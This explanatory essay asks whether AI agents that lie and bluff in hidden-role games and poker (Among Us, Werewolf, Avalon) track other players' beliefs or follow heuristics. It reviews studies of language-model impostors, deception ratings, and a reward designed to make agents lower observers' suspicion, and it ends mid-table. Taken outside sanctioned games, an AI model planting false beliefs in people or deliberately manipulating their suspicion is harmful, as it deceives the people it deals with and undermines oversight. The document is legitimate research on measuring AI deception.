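# Testing whether deceptive game-playing agents track other players' beliefs

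## What belief tracking means, and what a heuristic could do instead

Some artificial agents play games that reward concealment. They bluff at poker, and in Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us they lie about which side they are on. Such an agent may track beliefs, meaning that it estimates what the other players believe, updates the estimate as they see or miss events, and uses it to choose its actions. Or it may use a behavioural heuristic, meaning that it has learned which actions work after which cues and does not estimate anyone's beliefs. Both methods can produce the same lie at the same moment, so watching an agent lie does not show which one it is using.

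### Games, histories and policies

Most of the games in question are hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side and gain by concealing it. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines them formally. Players are randomly divided into two teams at the start, and whatever one team gains the other loses. Every member of one team knows who is on which team, but the other team, usually the majority, does not. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, the informed team agrees on a victim each night, and all the players vote each day on whom to eliminate. Poker differs in that it has no teams and players hide their cards instead of their roles.

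No player in such a game sees all of it. A player's observation history is everything it has seen, heard and done so far, and its policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps this history to the next action. Training by reward makes actions more likely if good results followed them. The reward depends on what the agent did and how the game went, not on how the policy arrived at the action. Belief trackers and heuristics can both respond only to what is in their observation history, so an agent that estimates what another player believes has to do so from its own observations.

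### Three kinds of belief

A state belief is an agent's own estimate of a hidden fact about the game, such as a card or a role. An attributed belief is its estimate of what another player believes, which may differ from the truth and from the agent's own view. A nested belief is an attributed belief about beliefs, such as what I think you think I believe.

An agent needs a state belief to guess who the werewolf is, and attributed beliefs, one for each villager, to know whom the villagers suspect. It can be good at one task and bad at the other. A villager may have identified the werewolf and still lose the vote because it misjudged whom the others suspect. The werewolf already knows every role, so its difficulty lies in what the other players believe. An experiment that scores agents on naming the werewolf measures state beliefs, and a high score doesn't show whether the agent has any idea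 whom the other players suspect.

An invented example puts numbers on this. Five players, Red, Blue, Green, White and Yellow, are still in the game after someone has killed a sixth. Red is the impostor and the others are crewmates. Each crewmate knows only its own innocence, so it starts by suspecting each of the four others with probability 1/4. Then Blue sees Red near the body. Suppose that such a sighting is six times likelier if the player in view is guilty than if that player is innocent. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on Red by six and leaves the weights on the three others alone:

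P(Red is the impostor, given the sighting) = 6 / (6 + 3) = 2/3

Blue now gives Green, White and Yellow 1/9 each. Green was elsewhere, saw nothing, and still suspects Red at 1/4.

The beliefs described so far are all state beliefs. Red holds attributed beliefs when it estimates that Blue suspects it with probability 2/3 and Green suspects it with probability 1/4. If Red heard footsteps and thinks there is an even chance that Blue looked in, it has to allow for Blue's suspicion being either 2/3 or 1/4, which average 11/24, or about 0.46. A nested belief is involved when Blue considers whether Red noticed the witness. If Blue believes that Red thinks no one saw it, Blue can let Red tell a false story at the next meeting before contradicting it.

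In *Mind Your Theory*, a position paper on language models, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) call such layers depth of mentalizing. At depth −1 an agent considers only its own policy, at depth 0 it also considers the other player's policy, and at depth 1 it also considers what the other player believes about the agent's policy. More depth does not always help. Drawing on research with biological agents, they note that cooperative tasks often need very little depth, that more depth helps in competition, and that an agent reasoning too deeply in a cooperative setting can come to suspect harm where there is none. A capable agent would therefore also have to decide when to consider other players' beliefs at all.

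### Two impostors and a camera

At the meeting, Red can tell its usual story, that it was in the engine room all along, or a changed story, that it had just found the body and was about to report it. If Blue saw Red near the body, the usual story would backfire, because Blue can contradict it immediately. The changed story is also risky, because it places Red at the scene. If Blue did not see Red there, the admission gains Red nothing, and it raises Green's suspicion from 1/4 to 2/3 if Green treats it like a sighting.

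Suppose one version of Red estimates what each possible witness knows and changes its story when somebody has probably seen it, while another follows the rule "change my story if someone was in the room". The two act alike and win equally often as long as the lights are on and witnesses see only what happens in their own room. They can differ when Blue watches by camera from a security office and a small light on the camera shows that it is in use. The first version can infer from the light that somebody has probably seen it and change its story, but the second doesn't count Blue as a witness because Blue was not in the room.

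| Situation (invented) | Blue's suspicion of Red | Red that estimates what Blue knows | Red that follows the room rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue in the room, lights on | 2/3 | changes story | changes story |
| Room empty, camera off | 1/4 | keeps usual story | keeps usual story |
| Room empty, Blue watching by camera | 2/3 | changes story | keeps usual story |
| Blue in the room, lights out, saw nothing | 1/4 | keeps usual story | changes story |

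If training contained only situations like the top two rows, reward did not favor either policy. The policies act differently in the camera and blackout cases. In the blackout, an agent following the rule gives information to a witness who had none.

However, someone who doubts that the first Red estimates anything can propose a better rule: "change my story if someone was in the room with the lights on, or if the camera light was on". This rule removes the separation because it matches every row of the table without using anyone's beliefs.

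### The logical problem

Comparative psychologists faced the same difficulty in asking whether chimpanzees reason about what others see and know. Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued this point in *Chimpanzee minds* using cases of deception. In one, a subordinate male uses his hand to hide the sign that he intends to mate while he watches a dominant male. He may be reasoning about what the dominant male can see, but an animal can only infer "he sees me" from something observable, such as which way the dominant male is facing, and responding to that cue alone would have been enough to produce the same behavior.

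In their alternative, a chimpanzee forms abstract categories of behaviour, predicts what usually follows each, and adjusts its own conduct. Anyone who explains deception by mental-state reasoning has to assume all of this too, and then adds a representation of a mental state without saying what only that representation can explain. More careful controls do not help, in their view. They write that "control will chase control with no end in sight", because each new control introduces another observable difference that the animal could use.

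This became known as the logical problem, and Halina (2015) lays out its steps in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*. A mindreader knows that an observable situation (s) leads to a cognitive state in the other party (cs), and that this state leads to a behaviour (b). The mindreader therefore also knows that s leads to b. For any single experiment, the sceptic can then say that knowledge of the direct link from s to b produced the result.

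The philosopher Robert Lurz turned this into a procedure, which Buckner describes in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*. Applied here, it starts with the claim that Red expects Blue to accuse it because Red thinks Blue believes Red is guilty. The next step is to identify the observable grounds Red had for attributing that belief, such as Blue's presence in a lit room or the camera light. Replacing the attribution with those grounds gives a behaviour-reading hypothesis that makes the same prediction.

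Almost by definition, a trained policy's play alone cannot show that it tracks beliefs. A belief-tracking policy uses its history to estimate what Blue believes, then uses that estimate to choose an action. Together, the two steps are one function from histories to actions. A table listing the policy's action for every possible history would produce exactly the same play without estimating anything.

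No network could hold that table for a game of realistic size. The five- and six-player versions of Avalon that Carminati and colleagues solved have more than 10^56 information sets, each a group of positions that look the same to the player whose turn it is. A network that plays such a game well has to treat enormous numbers of histories alike. It might group them by the beliefs they would produce in other players, or by surface features that happened to accompany those beliefs during training.

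Some simple heuristics work in surprisingly many cases. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* discusses the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it. An infant using this rule would correctly expect someone who didn't see the object being moved to search the old place, without attributing any belief to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes a related proposal by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill, who suggest that animals may keep "registrations", which are records of which individual had which object in view at which place. A Red that kept such records would handle the camera as easily as the room.

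It seems reasonable to count the log as a thin sort of attributed belief, since it represents another player's information and Red can update it. But it has limits that a fuller model of belief would not. Apperly and Butterfill expect registrations to fail when it matters how someone would describe what they saw, and when beliefs are about other beliefs. Suppose Blue saw a figure near the body but could not tell who it was. The log would record that Blue saw Red, so Red would admit to Blue that it was there, even though Blue had not identified it.

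### Replies from parsimony and from new cases

Both camps have claimed that their account is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's diagrams of the dispute. In the behaviour-reading diagram, one variable stands between what an animal observes and what it does, which is its beliefs about the other's behaviour. The mindreading diagram adds a second variable, beliefs about the other's mind, which sceptics propose to remove. Defenders of mindreading count rules instead, since one attributed mental state can replace a whole list of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two defenders, Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers, found that sceptics needed at least nine rules to cover the chimpanzee experiments of the time.

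Which count matters depends on what makes a hypothesis simple, and the participants have used different measures. In *Reading minds in behaviour*, the philosopher Bennett writes that he accepted the preference for economical explanations for years but came to think that no deep truth lies behind it. He advises looking for behaviour that only one of the rival hypotheses predicts. An animal that screams may want the others to climb trees, or it may want them to think that a leopard is nearby, and in some situation these two aims ought to lead to different behaviour.

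Parsimony does give some reason to doubt that Red was following a behaviour rule. The simple room rule was wrong about the camera, and the repaired rule has two more conditions, both added after the result was known. Halina, quoting Fletcher and Carruthers, objects that behaviour rules in general "predict" a finding only after somebody has made it.

Her main reply is to test Red in several different situations instead of relying on one experiment. She uses John Stuart Mill's method of agreement, which looks for the one thing that a varied set of cases has in common. In the example, Blue might learn that Red was near the body through a camera, through a hole in the wall, from a footprint, or from something White said. These cues look nothing alike, but they all have the same effect on Blue's beliefs. Suppose Red changes its story the first time it meets each cue, and keeps its story when a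 similar cue leaves Blue ignorant. A rule about cues would then be just a list, and the only principle connecting the items would be their effect on Blue's beliefs, which the sceptic wanted to avoid.

Sober adds a statistical test. If an agent uses a single mental-state variable for two tasks with different cues, its success on one should correlate with its success on the other, even after controlling for the cues. An agent with a separate, unconnected rule for each task should show no such correlation. Andrews doubts that this test would distinguish the hypotheses, because a behaviour reader could also unify its rules under a non-mental concept such as "detection". Litmus paper detects acid without having a mind, and an agent might group a camera and a footprint as two ways for a rival to detect it.

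Buckner gives an everyday example of how far such grouping can go. A Japanese colleague was learning to drive in Germany. In Japan, a flashing red light at night means stop, and a flashing yellow one marks the road with right of way. The colleague saw a German driver slow down at a flashing yellow light, concluded that yellow there worked like red at home, and could immediately predict that the crossing traffic would not give way. He got a new case right by treating different situations as having the same consequences for behaviour. So a correct response to something new is evidence against a narrow rule, but not necessarily against every rule.

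Halina replies to the sceptic who keeps retreating in this way that the rival hypothesis must be either a null hypothesis or an empirical one. If it is a null hypothesis that experimenters must reject before they say anything about minds, no experiment could succeed, because all mindreaders work from observable cues. If it is an empirical hypothesis about which rules the animal has, it must make predictions in advance that could turn out to be wrong. Buckner makes a similar point with cows. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure, yet few would conclude that people have concepts only of these cues and not of a cow.

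This argument seems right, but it does not show that any particular agent tracks beliefs. A test is informative to the extent that it rules out a heuristic that someone has actually written down and that the agent could plausibly have learned. Wagner and colleagues are similarly strict about language models. In their view, success at a task shows that a model can reason about another's beliefs only when the task requires that reasoning, and even then not if the success comes from spurious correlations.

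Researchers who study artificial agents have an advantage here over those who study animals. Povinelli and Vonk worried about cues that a chimpanzee had met before or had evolved to exploit. If an agent learned a game from scratch, its developers can check whether a camera ever appeared in training. They can also replay the same moment with one thing changed. The advantage is smaller with a language model, because its training text may contain many accounts of people catching liars on camera.

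### What "genuine" could require

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as genuine belief tracking. Buckner concludes that the dispute about animals cannot end until the participants agree on when one mental state represents another, or stop framing the question that way. There are three possible standards for game-playing agents.

The most demanding definition requires an internal representation that drives action. Some quantity in the network must vary with what Blue believes, and the part of the network that chooses Red's story must use it. Halina uses a similar definition, taken from the sceptics, in which a variable carries information about another's cognitive state if it varies reliably with that state and the system that consumes the variable can use it to infer changes in the state. A network that contained a readable trace of Blue's suspicion but didn't use it to choose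 the story would not be tracking Blue's beliefs in this sense.

On a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a robust pattern of behaviour is enough to show that Red tracks beliefs. If describing Red as caring what Blue believes predicts its behaviour across many different situations, and no list of cues predicts it as well, then Red tracks beliefs in the only sense that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the ethologist Carolyn Ristau applied Dennett's ideas to piping plovers, which nest on the ground and lure predators away by pretending to have a broken wing. The birds shifted the display as the predator moved, kept it mostly within the predator's view, and flew off once the predator was far enough away. Ristau thought this behaviour flexible enough to say that a plover wants to lead the intruder from the nest, but she left open whether it also wants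 the intruder to believe that it is injured. This second question is the one at issue with Red. Andrews defends a similar view, that knowing the right regularities in behaviour is sometimes the same as knowing about mental states.

Game theory uses a weaker notion of belief. An analyst derives a probability distribution from the players' strategies and assigns it to a player at each decision. The player's choice makes sense under this distribution, but nothing inside the player has to correspond to it. Carminati and colleagues define their equilibrium entirely by strategies and expected results. The uninformed team picks the joint strategy that does best against an informed team that knows the strategy and responds as well as it can. Deception results from this calculation. In their construction with a trusted mediator, hidden adversaries may send false information, but only in messages that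 some honest player could also have sent, since any other message would expose them at once. Red could obey that constraint perfectly, and so play as if it held beliefs, without estimating how suspicious Blue is.

*What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (Aru and Vicente, 2018) illustrates how easily the standards are confused. Aru and Vicente describe an agent that learned from reward to take food mostly when a dominant rival could not see it. They write that the agent behaves as if it took the rival's view into account, and they count this as basic perspective taking. This is a fair description of the agent's play. To meet the pattern standard, however, the behaviour would also have to persist across changes in how the rival gets to see the food, and the representation standard requires evidence from inside the network.

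The standard we need depends on what we want to conclude about a deceptive agent. The as-if standard is enough to say that an agent is a dangerous opponent at Avalon under the usual rules, however it arrives at its lies. A forecast that the agent will still deceive well when opponents learn things through a channel it has never encountered needs at least the robust pattern, because a heuristic tuned to the old channels would fail. An overseer could find the agent's picture of its opponents inside the network, and stop the deception by altering it, only if there is a representation that drives the agent's actions. It is less clear which standard intent requires. Both versions of Red plant a false belief in Green, but only the Red that estimates beliefs could be choosing its words for that effect. People who accept the pattern standard will attribute intent to that Red more readily than people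 who want to see the mechanism.

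## What winning and bluffing show

A bluff in poker also plants a false belief, and in the smallest version of the game one can work out on paper how often a good player should bluff. Kuhn poker, named after the mathematician Harold Kuhn, has two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a bet, the second player either calls by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins, or folds and loses the pot. After a check, the second player either checks too, in which case the higher card wins, or bets, in which case the first player must call or fold.

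### A bluffing rate without a belief

If the first player checks, a second player holding the jack can win only by betting and making the first player fold, because the jack loses to both other cards. Betting the king wins one or two chips, while checking it wins one. The second player therefore always bets the king after a check, and bets the jack with some probability b. With the queen, the second player does best to check, since a first player holding the jack would fold to a bet and one holding the king would call.

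When the first player holds the queen and faces a bet, the second player has either the king or the jack, which were equally likely before the bet. The second player always bets with the king but bets with the jack only a fraction b of the time, so the two cases now have weights 1 and b. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, for a weighted total of 2b − 2. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a weighted total of −(1 + b).

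If calling were better, the first player would always call and bluffing would only lose money. If folding were better, the first player would always fold and the second should bluff with every jack. Neither situation is stable, so in equilibrium the two options must be worth the same:

2b − 2 = −(1 + b), which gives b = 1/3

The calculation does involve a belief, which the analyst assigns to the first player. At this rate one bet in four comes from a jack, and a first player who holds the queen and believes this has no reason to prefer calling to folding. A program can store the number 1/3 in a table, draw a random number and bluff optimally without representing what anybody believes. A program that did estimate the first player's beliefs would win no more against a first player who also plays the equilibrium.

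The table gives up some profit against weaker players. If the first player always checks and then calls only with the king, bluffing with every jack would lose half a chip per hand on average, while checking it would lose a whole chip. A program that adapted to this opponent would do better than the table, but it could adapt by counting how often the opponent folds. That count records behaviour, and the program could use it without attributing any beliefs to the opponent.

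### Agents trained from scratch

Hidden-role games are too large for such a table, so agents learn a policy instead. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a game in which four Crewmates carry fuel to the centre of a ship. One Impostor, who knows everyone's role, tries to stop them with a short-range freezing beam. A vote begins when a Crewmate outside the beam's range sees the Impostor freeze somebody, or when 200 steps have passed since the last vote. The players cannot talk, but for 25 steps they can see one another's votes and change their own. The Crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or by voting out the Impostor, and the Impostor wins once only one Crewmate is still active.

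Kopparapu and colleagues trained five agents together for a billion steps in each of ten runs with different random seeds. In five runs, the Impostor came to win by freezing the Crewmates. In three, the Crewmates won by voting, and in two, mainly by delivering fuel. The researchers call these outcomes equilibria, meaning states where joint training settled because the winning side won too efficiently for the losing side to learn a reply. They explain that these are not equilibria in the game-theoretic sense.

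An Impostor's win rate therefore depended heavily on what its opponents happened to learn. Each agent always met the same four others in the same roles, so a high win rate might not carry over to different Crewmates. A simpler agent design led to the freezing outcome in all ten runs. The design that produced all three outcomes was also trained to predict each player's role, a task that trains a state belief rather than an attributed one.

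In some runs the Impostor froze only isolated Crewmates. This looks like concern about witnesses, but reward alone could teach the rule "fire when only one Crewmate is in view", because a witnessed freezing triggers a vote that can end the game. In one episode the Impostor shot at the pink Crewmate and missed, and the group then voted out pink. Kopparapu and colleagues suggest, as an after-the-fact interpretation, that the others could not tell which of the two had fired. The Impostor may have benefited from the confusion without trying to cause it.

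### Ratings and transcripts from Among Us

Language models can talk to one another, and they may already know from their training text how people play these games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of *Among Us* with five crewmates and two impostors, and gave the models the rules but no advice on how to deceive. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or removing both impostors. Impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or if 50 steps pass before the crewmates win.

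They ran 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, and rated each model's play as an impostor with a "Deception Elo", adapted from the rating system used in chess. An impostor with rating R_i, facing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, has an expected chance of winning of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

Every model starts with a rating of 1500. After a game, its rating becomes R_i + 32(S − E), where R_i is its rating before the game, S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its expected probability of winning. An impostor rated 1700 against crewmates averaging 1500 should win about 76% of the time, so a win adds about 8 points and a loss subtracts about 24.

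Reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before they answer, did much better than the others as impostors. They had no comparable lead in "Detection Elo", a similar rating of play as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress at the frontier favours deception over detection. The ratings show that these models were harder to beat as impostors, but they are calculated only from wins and losses, not from what an impostor said or what anyone believed afterwards. Calling the result a deception rating assumes that deception is central to winning. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes on one model's activations, but these are separate evidence and do not affect the rating.

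In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) examined what the players said. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 as every player, 100 games in each of 11 set-ups, with four to eight players and varying numbers of impostors. Each meeting had three rounds of discussion before a vote. A second language model, Gemini, sorted deceptive utterances into falsification (saying something false), concealment (leaving out a relevant fact) and equivocation (being misleadingly vague or noncommittal). On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with the human coders 86% of the time, and the two humans agreed with each other 73% of the time.

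Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or unclassifiable. In a regression on game results, none of the three types predicted who won. Each extra equivocation multiplied the odds of winning by 1.00, meaning it had no effect, and the estimates for falsification (0.82) and concealment (0.96) were not statistically significant. The number of impostors and whether the crew's discussions ended in ejections strongly predicted the outcome.

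Games with more ejections also contained more equivocation, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger take this as a sign that impostors become more evasive under suspicion. The correlation may partly arise because an ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds utterances to be counted. Equivocation was also the most common type of deception in every role. Crewmates have no role to hide, so some of this vagueness is probably just how Llama 3.2 talks. Milkowski and Weninger suggest this is because safety training penalises outright falsehood but not vagueness. An impostor that speaks vaguely from habit could mislead other players without estimating what they believe.

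The lack of a link with winning doesn't show that these impostors failed to track beliefs either. An impostor might know whom the crew suspected and still be unable to change their minds. It might also equivocate enough to survive one meeting, then lose because the crew finished its tasks.

### What else goes into a win

The 50-step limit in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version allows an impostor to win without deceiving anyone. It can hide in an empty room, never kill or speak, and still win if the crewmates are too slow with their tasks. Two of the six other players are impostors, so each crewmate starts with a 1/3 suspicion of every other player. The hidden impostor does nothing to lower that probability, but winning still raises its Deception Elo. Milkowski and Weninger's version has no time limit, so the same policy would lose as soon as the crew finished its tasks.

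Teammates also affect the score. A win raises the rating of both impostors, even if one of them did all the killing and talking. Opponents affect it too, because a crew that votes badly makes any impostor look persuasive.

A contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference shows how large such effects can be. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by its organisers and participating teams, includes an audit of the results. One of the contest's four games was Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Werewolf. In the final stage, about half of the 882 games contained at least one error, usually an invalid move. The top-ranked agent among the smaller models made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129, and in 61 games an opponent's error ended the game. Games that ended this way lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game. The organisers conclude that the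 Secret Mafia ranking mostly measured the ability to survive other agents' mistakes.

Agents across the contest also won more often as mafia than in their other roles. One team reported that changes to its agent raised its win rate as a villager from 16% to 60%, while its mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%. Several teams found their models reluctant to lie outright as mafia. So a high win rate in a deceptive role may be due in large part to the role itself. The audit recommends reporting results separately for each role, and the organisers have released a fixed set of reliable opponents for testing new agents.

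### A player who wants to be voted out

These corrections make win rate a cleaner measure, but an agent could still win by following cues. In ordinary Werewolf, for example, a villager can vote for whoever seems most suspicious. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) tries to make this rule fail by adding a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote it out. If they do, the villagers and the werewolves both lose.

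Each game has six villagers, a doctor who can protect one player each night, two werewolves and the Jester. One model plays all ten seats. Mittal ran 20 games with each of three models, and in half of the games a language model wrote lessons afterward for the next Jester to read. After every public statement, the other players rated how suspicious it seemed, from 0 to 1. The werewolves and the Jester averaged between 0.65 and 0.81, and the villagers and the doctor between 0.22 and 0.51.

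The Jester won 33 of the 60 games, the villagers 22 and the werewolves 5. In many games the werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day, even though this could only hurt their own chances of winning.

| Model | Jester wins (without lessons → with lessons) | Games in which werewolves voted for the Jester on day 1 (without → with) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70% → 60% | 70% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% → 70% | 30% → 20% |
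| Llama-3.3-70B | 40% → 60% | 30% → 40% |

Each percentage comes from ten games, so one game changes it by ten points. The Jester also kept the same player name in all of these runs, which the models might have picked up on. Mittal therefore ran about 30 more GPT-4.1 games per condition with the roles shuffled. The werewolves still voted for the Jester on the first day, and with lessons they did so in 93% of games.

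For comparison, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager and had GPT-4.1 play the same game. The villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% when the Jester was present and roles were also shuffled. Mittal concludes that the villagers won every game without the Jester by acting on suspicion, which the Jester makes unreliable.

That explanation is plausible, but villagers could expect a fall to about 35% even if they reasoned well. Suppose they correctly identify the three most suspicious players, and nothing distinguishes the Jester from the two werewolves. If they vote the three out in random order, both werewolves go before the Jester one time in three. This calculation ignores the killings at night, but it suggests that the villagers may have lacked information that reasoning could not have supplied.

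### A missed incentive or a missing belief

The werewolves are better placed than the villagers. Each knows who the other werewolf is, so if anyone else attracts strong suspicion, that player is either the Jester or an innocent under false suspicion. The gap in the suspicion ratings makes the Jester the better guess. The werewolf then has to remember that the Jester wants to be voted out and that voting the Jester out would end the game in a loss. The guess about the role is a state belief, and the other two facts concern a player's goal and the rules. No step requires the werewolf to estimate what another player believes.

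A werewolf that tracked beliefs well might be more likely to make this mistake. If it knew whom the villagers suspected, it would have a reason to vote with them, because disagreeing could draw attention to itself. It would then lose because it overlooked the Jester's incentive. But a werewolf that estimated nobody's beliefs could avoid the mistake by following the rule "never vote for the main suspect on the first day".

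The werewolves' prompt, like those of the villagers and the doctor, warned them not to vote someone out merely for looking suspicious, since that player might be the Jester. Mittal therefore tested whether they could recognise the Jester. DeepSeek-V3.1, acting as an outside judge, read the public transcripts and guessed every player's role. It identified the villagers 83.5% of the time but the Jester only 25.1% of the time, about what random guessing among four roles would give. It did no better at identifying the Jester when judging from a werewolf's position (25.9%). Mittal infers that the werewolves had not recognised the Jester and were following the same suspicion cue as everyone else.

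However, the judge provides only weak evidence of what a werewolf could have known. It is one of the three models whose reasoning is in question, and a werewolf that used its private knowledge should beat chance by ruling out its partner. The werewolves seem to fail to combine that knowledge with the Jester's incentive. Mittal calls this a failure of "multi-hop theory of mind", but defines the term by behaviour and makes no claim about internal representations.

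Two other results are hard to interpret. The share of GPT-4.1 werewolves voting for the Jester fell from 60% in the first round to zero by the second, and Mittal takes this as a sign that they noticed the mistake. But a game ends when the players vote out the Jester, so the later rounds include only games in which they had not yet done so. The werewolves also killed the Jester at night in six of GPT-4.1's 20 main games. Mittal counts this as self-sabotage because it uses up a kill without bringing the werewolves closer to the numbers they need. But it removes a rival who could end the game at the next vote, so a werewolf that understood the Jester perfectly might choose to do it.

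The Jester's own task comes closer to requiring an agent to attribute beliefs to others, because the Jester has to look like a werewolf to the villagers without letting the werewolves recognise it as the Jester. About 15% of the lessons from DeepSeek-V3.1's games contrasted two ways in which others might see the Jester. One lesson was to vote against the consensus to look like a werewolf, but only after the main suspect had gone, to avoid looking like a villager. DeepSeek's Jester improved the most with lessons, but Llama's also improved, and none of Llama's lessons drew such a contrast. The next Jester can also follow a lesson like this as a written instruction about when to cast which vote, much as the poker program follows its table, without working out again what the others will think.

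### What a result can support

A win rate measures an agent's competence in a given role, under particular rules and against particular opponents. The different outcomes in Hidden Agenda and the effect of a time limit both suggest that the rate may not hold when the opponents or the rules change.

Results can also count against a simple rule when the game includes a situation where following the rule loses. If werewolves voted with the crowd against suspicious villagers but held back when the main suspect was the Jester, the rule "vote for whoever looks most suspicious" would be wrong. DeepSeek's werewolves held back from the Jester on the first day in 70% to 80% of games, but that alone is weak evidence against the rule. GPT-4.1's votes followed suspicion more closely than those of the other two models, so DeepSeek's werewolves may have avoided the Jester partly because their votes were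 more scattered. Even if werewolves did vote with the crowd against villagers and hold back from the Jester, they could be following the rule "vote with the crowd unless the suspect is probably the Jester", which depends on a hidden role and a goal, not on what anyone believes.

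## Agents built with a model of others' beliefs

Designers who build a belief model into an agent know that the model exists and do not have to infer it from votes or bluffs. They still have to find out whose beliefs it represents and whether the agent's actions depend on it.

### One set of probabilities for the whole table

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, DeepRole, an agent that plays five-player Avalon. Three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows every role. One Spy, the Assassin, can still win the game for the Spies at the end by guessing who Merlin is. In each round, a player proposes a team for a mission and all five vote on it openly. If they approve the team, its members secretly choose success or failure, though Resistance members must choose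 success. Everyone then learns how many members chose failure, but not who they were.

There are ten possible pairs of Spies. Any of the other three players could be Merlin and either Spy could be the Assassin, which makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible role assignments. DeepRole keeps a probability for each and updates it from the public history of the game:

b(r | h) ∝ b(r) × C(r, h) × π₁(h, r) × … × π₅(h, r)

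Here r is a role assignment, h is the public history, and b(r) is the starting probability of 1/60. Each π is the probability that one player would have acted as it did if r were true and it had the information its role in r provides. C is 0 if the history rules r out and 1 otherwise. The formula multiplies probabilities calculated separately for each player, so without C it could leave some probability on an assignment in which a mission failed with only Resistance members on it.

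DeepRole chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game and recalculating these probabilities along each one. Where the search stops, a neural network uses the probabilities to estimate how good the position is for each player, given what that player would know. When DeepRole is a Spy and considers sabotaging a mission, the search therefore accounts for how the failed mission would change the probabilities.

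These are the beliefs of an outsider who sees only public events, and the players know more. Suppose Ada and Ben go on the first mission and one failure card turns up. To keep the numbers simple, assume that a Spy sabotages half the time and that the proposals and votes carry no information. Seven of the ten possible pairs of Spies include Ada or Ben, and they are equally likely because each would produce exactly one failure with probability 1/2. Ada is in four of them, so for an outsider the probability that she is a Spy is 4/7. If Ben is in the Resistance, he knows that he did not sabotage the mission, so he is certain that Ada did. If Cleo is an ordinary Resistance member who stayed behind, she can rule out the pairs that include her, leaving five. Ada is in three of those, so for Cleo the probability is 3/5.

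If Ada is the Spy, she can calculate all of these numbers from the same 60 probabilities. For each observer, she removes the assignments that the observer knows to be false and rescales the rest. A posterior from public history therefore gives her attributed beliefs as well as state beliefs, but only if two conditions hold. First, all the evidence about roles must be public or follow from a player's own role. Second, the observers must expect the same strategies as DeepRole does and update by Bayes' rule. The invented game with Red and Blue fails the first condition because Blue saw Red near the body and Green did not, so no single public estimate can yield both Blue's 2/3 and Green's 1/4.

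The other conditions are harder to meet when the opponents are human. Serrino and colleagues let DeepRole play on a website where the human players could chat, but DeepRole neither sent nor read messages. The probability it assigned to the true pair of Spies tended to rise over a game, which tests its beliefs about the game state. If someone had used the chat to persuade the other players that a suspect was innocent, DeepRole's estimate of what they believed would have been out of date.

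DeepRole still played well in games with four humans. Its side won 60.0% of 80 games, compared with 48.1% when the fifth player was also human. As a Spy, DeepRole won 67.4% of games, compared with 59.7% for a human, but it played only 43 games in that role and the difference is about the size of its standard error.

### A reward for misleading an observer

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rejected Avalon because its players share so much information. In their own game, Rescue the General, soldiers move around a map and see only the tiles near them. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier earns points by harvesting trees, whatever happens to the general. The soldiers cannot talk, and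 only the red one can see which team the others belong to.

The red player gets a bonus for actions that should make observers less inclined to think it is red. Aitchison and colleagues call this Bayesian belief manipulation. For one blue observer, the calculation starts with the ratio

ρ = π_red(a | h′) / [π_red(a | h′) P(red) + π_green(a | h′) P(green) + π_blue(a | h′) P(blue)]

Here a is the red player's action, and π_green(a | h′), for example, is the probability that a green soldier would take that action given the history h′. This history is what red thinks the observer thinks red has seen, which is a nested belief. P(red) is red's estimate of how strongly the observer already suspects it, which is an attributed belief. The ratio ρ is the factor by which Bayes' rule would multiply the observer's suspicion, so the bonus, −log(ρ), is positive if suspicion falls and negative if it rises.

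A blue observer who knows only how many soldiers there are of each color can infer that the other five are one red, one green and three blue. For each of them, the observer therefore starts with probabilities of 0.2 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.6 for blue. The bonus calculation below uses invented probabilities for three actions.

| Red's action | Chance that a red, green or blue soldier would do this | ρ | Observer's suspicion | Bonus |
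|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots at the general, and the observer knows that red can see him | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.78 | 0.20 → 0.56 | −1.02 |
| Fires the same shot, but the observer does not know that the general is there | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0 |
| Walks to a tree | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 → 0.11 | +0.59 |

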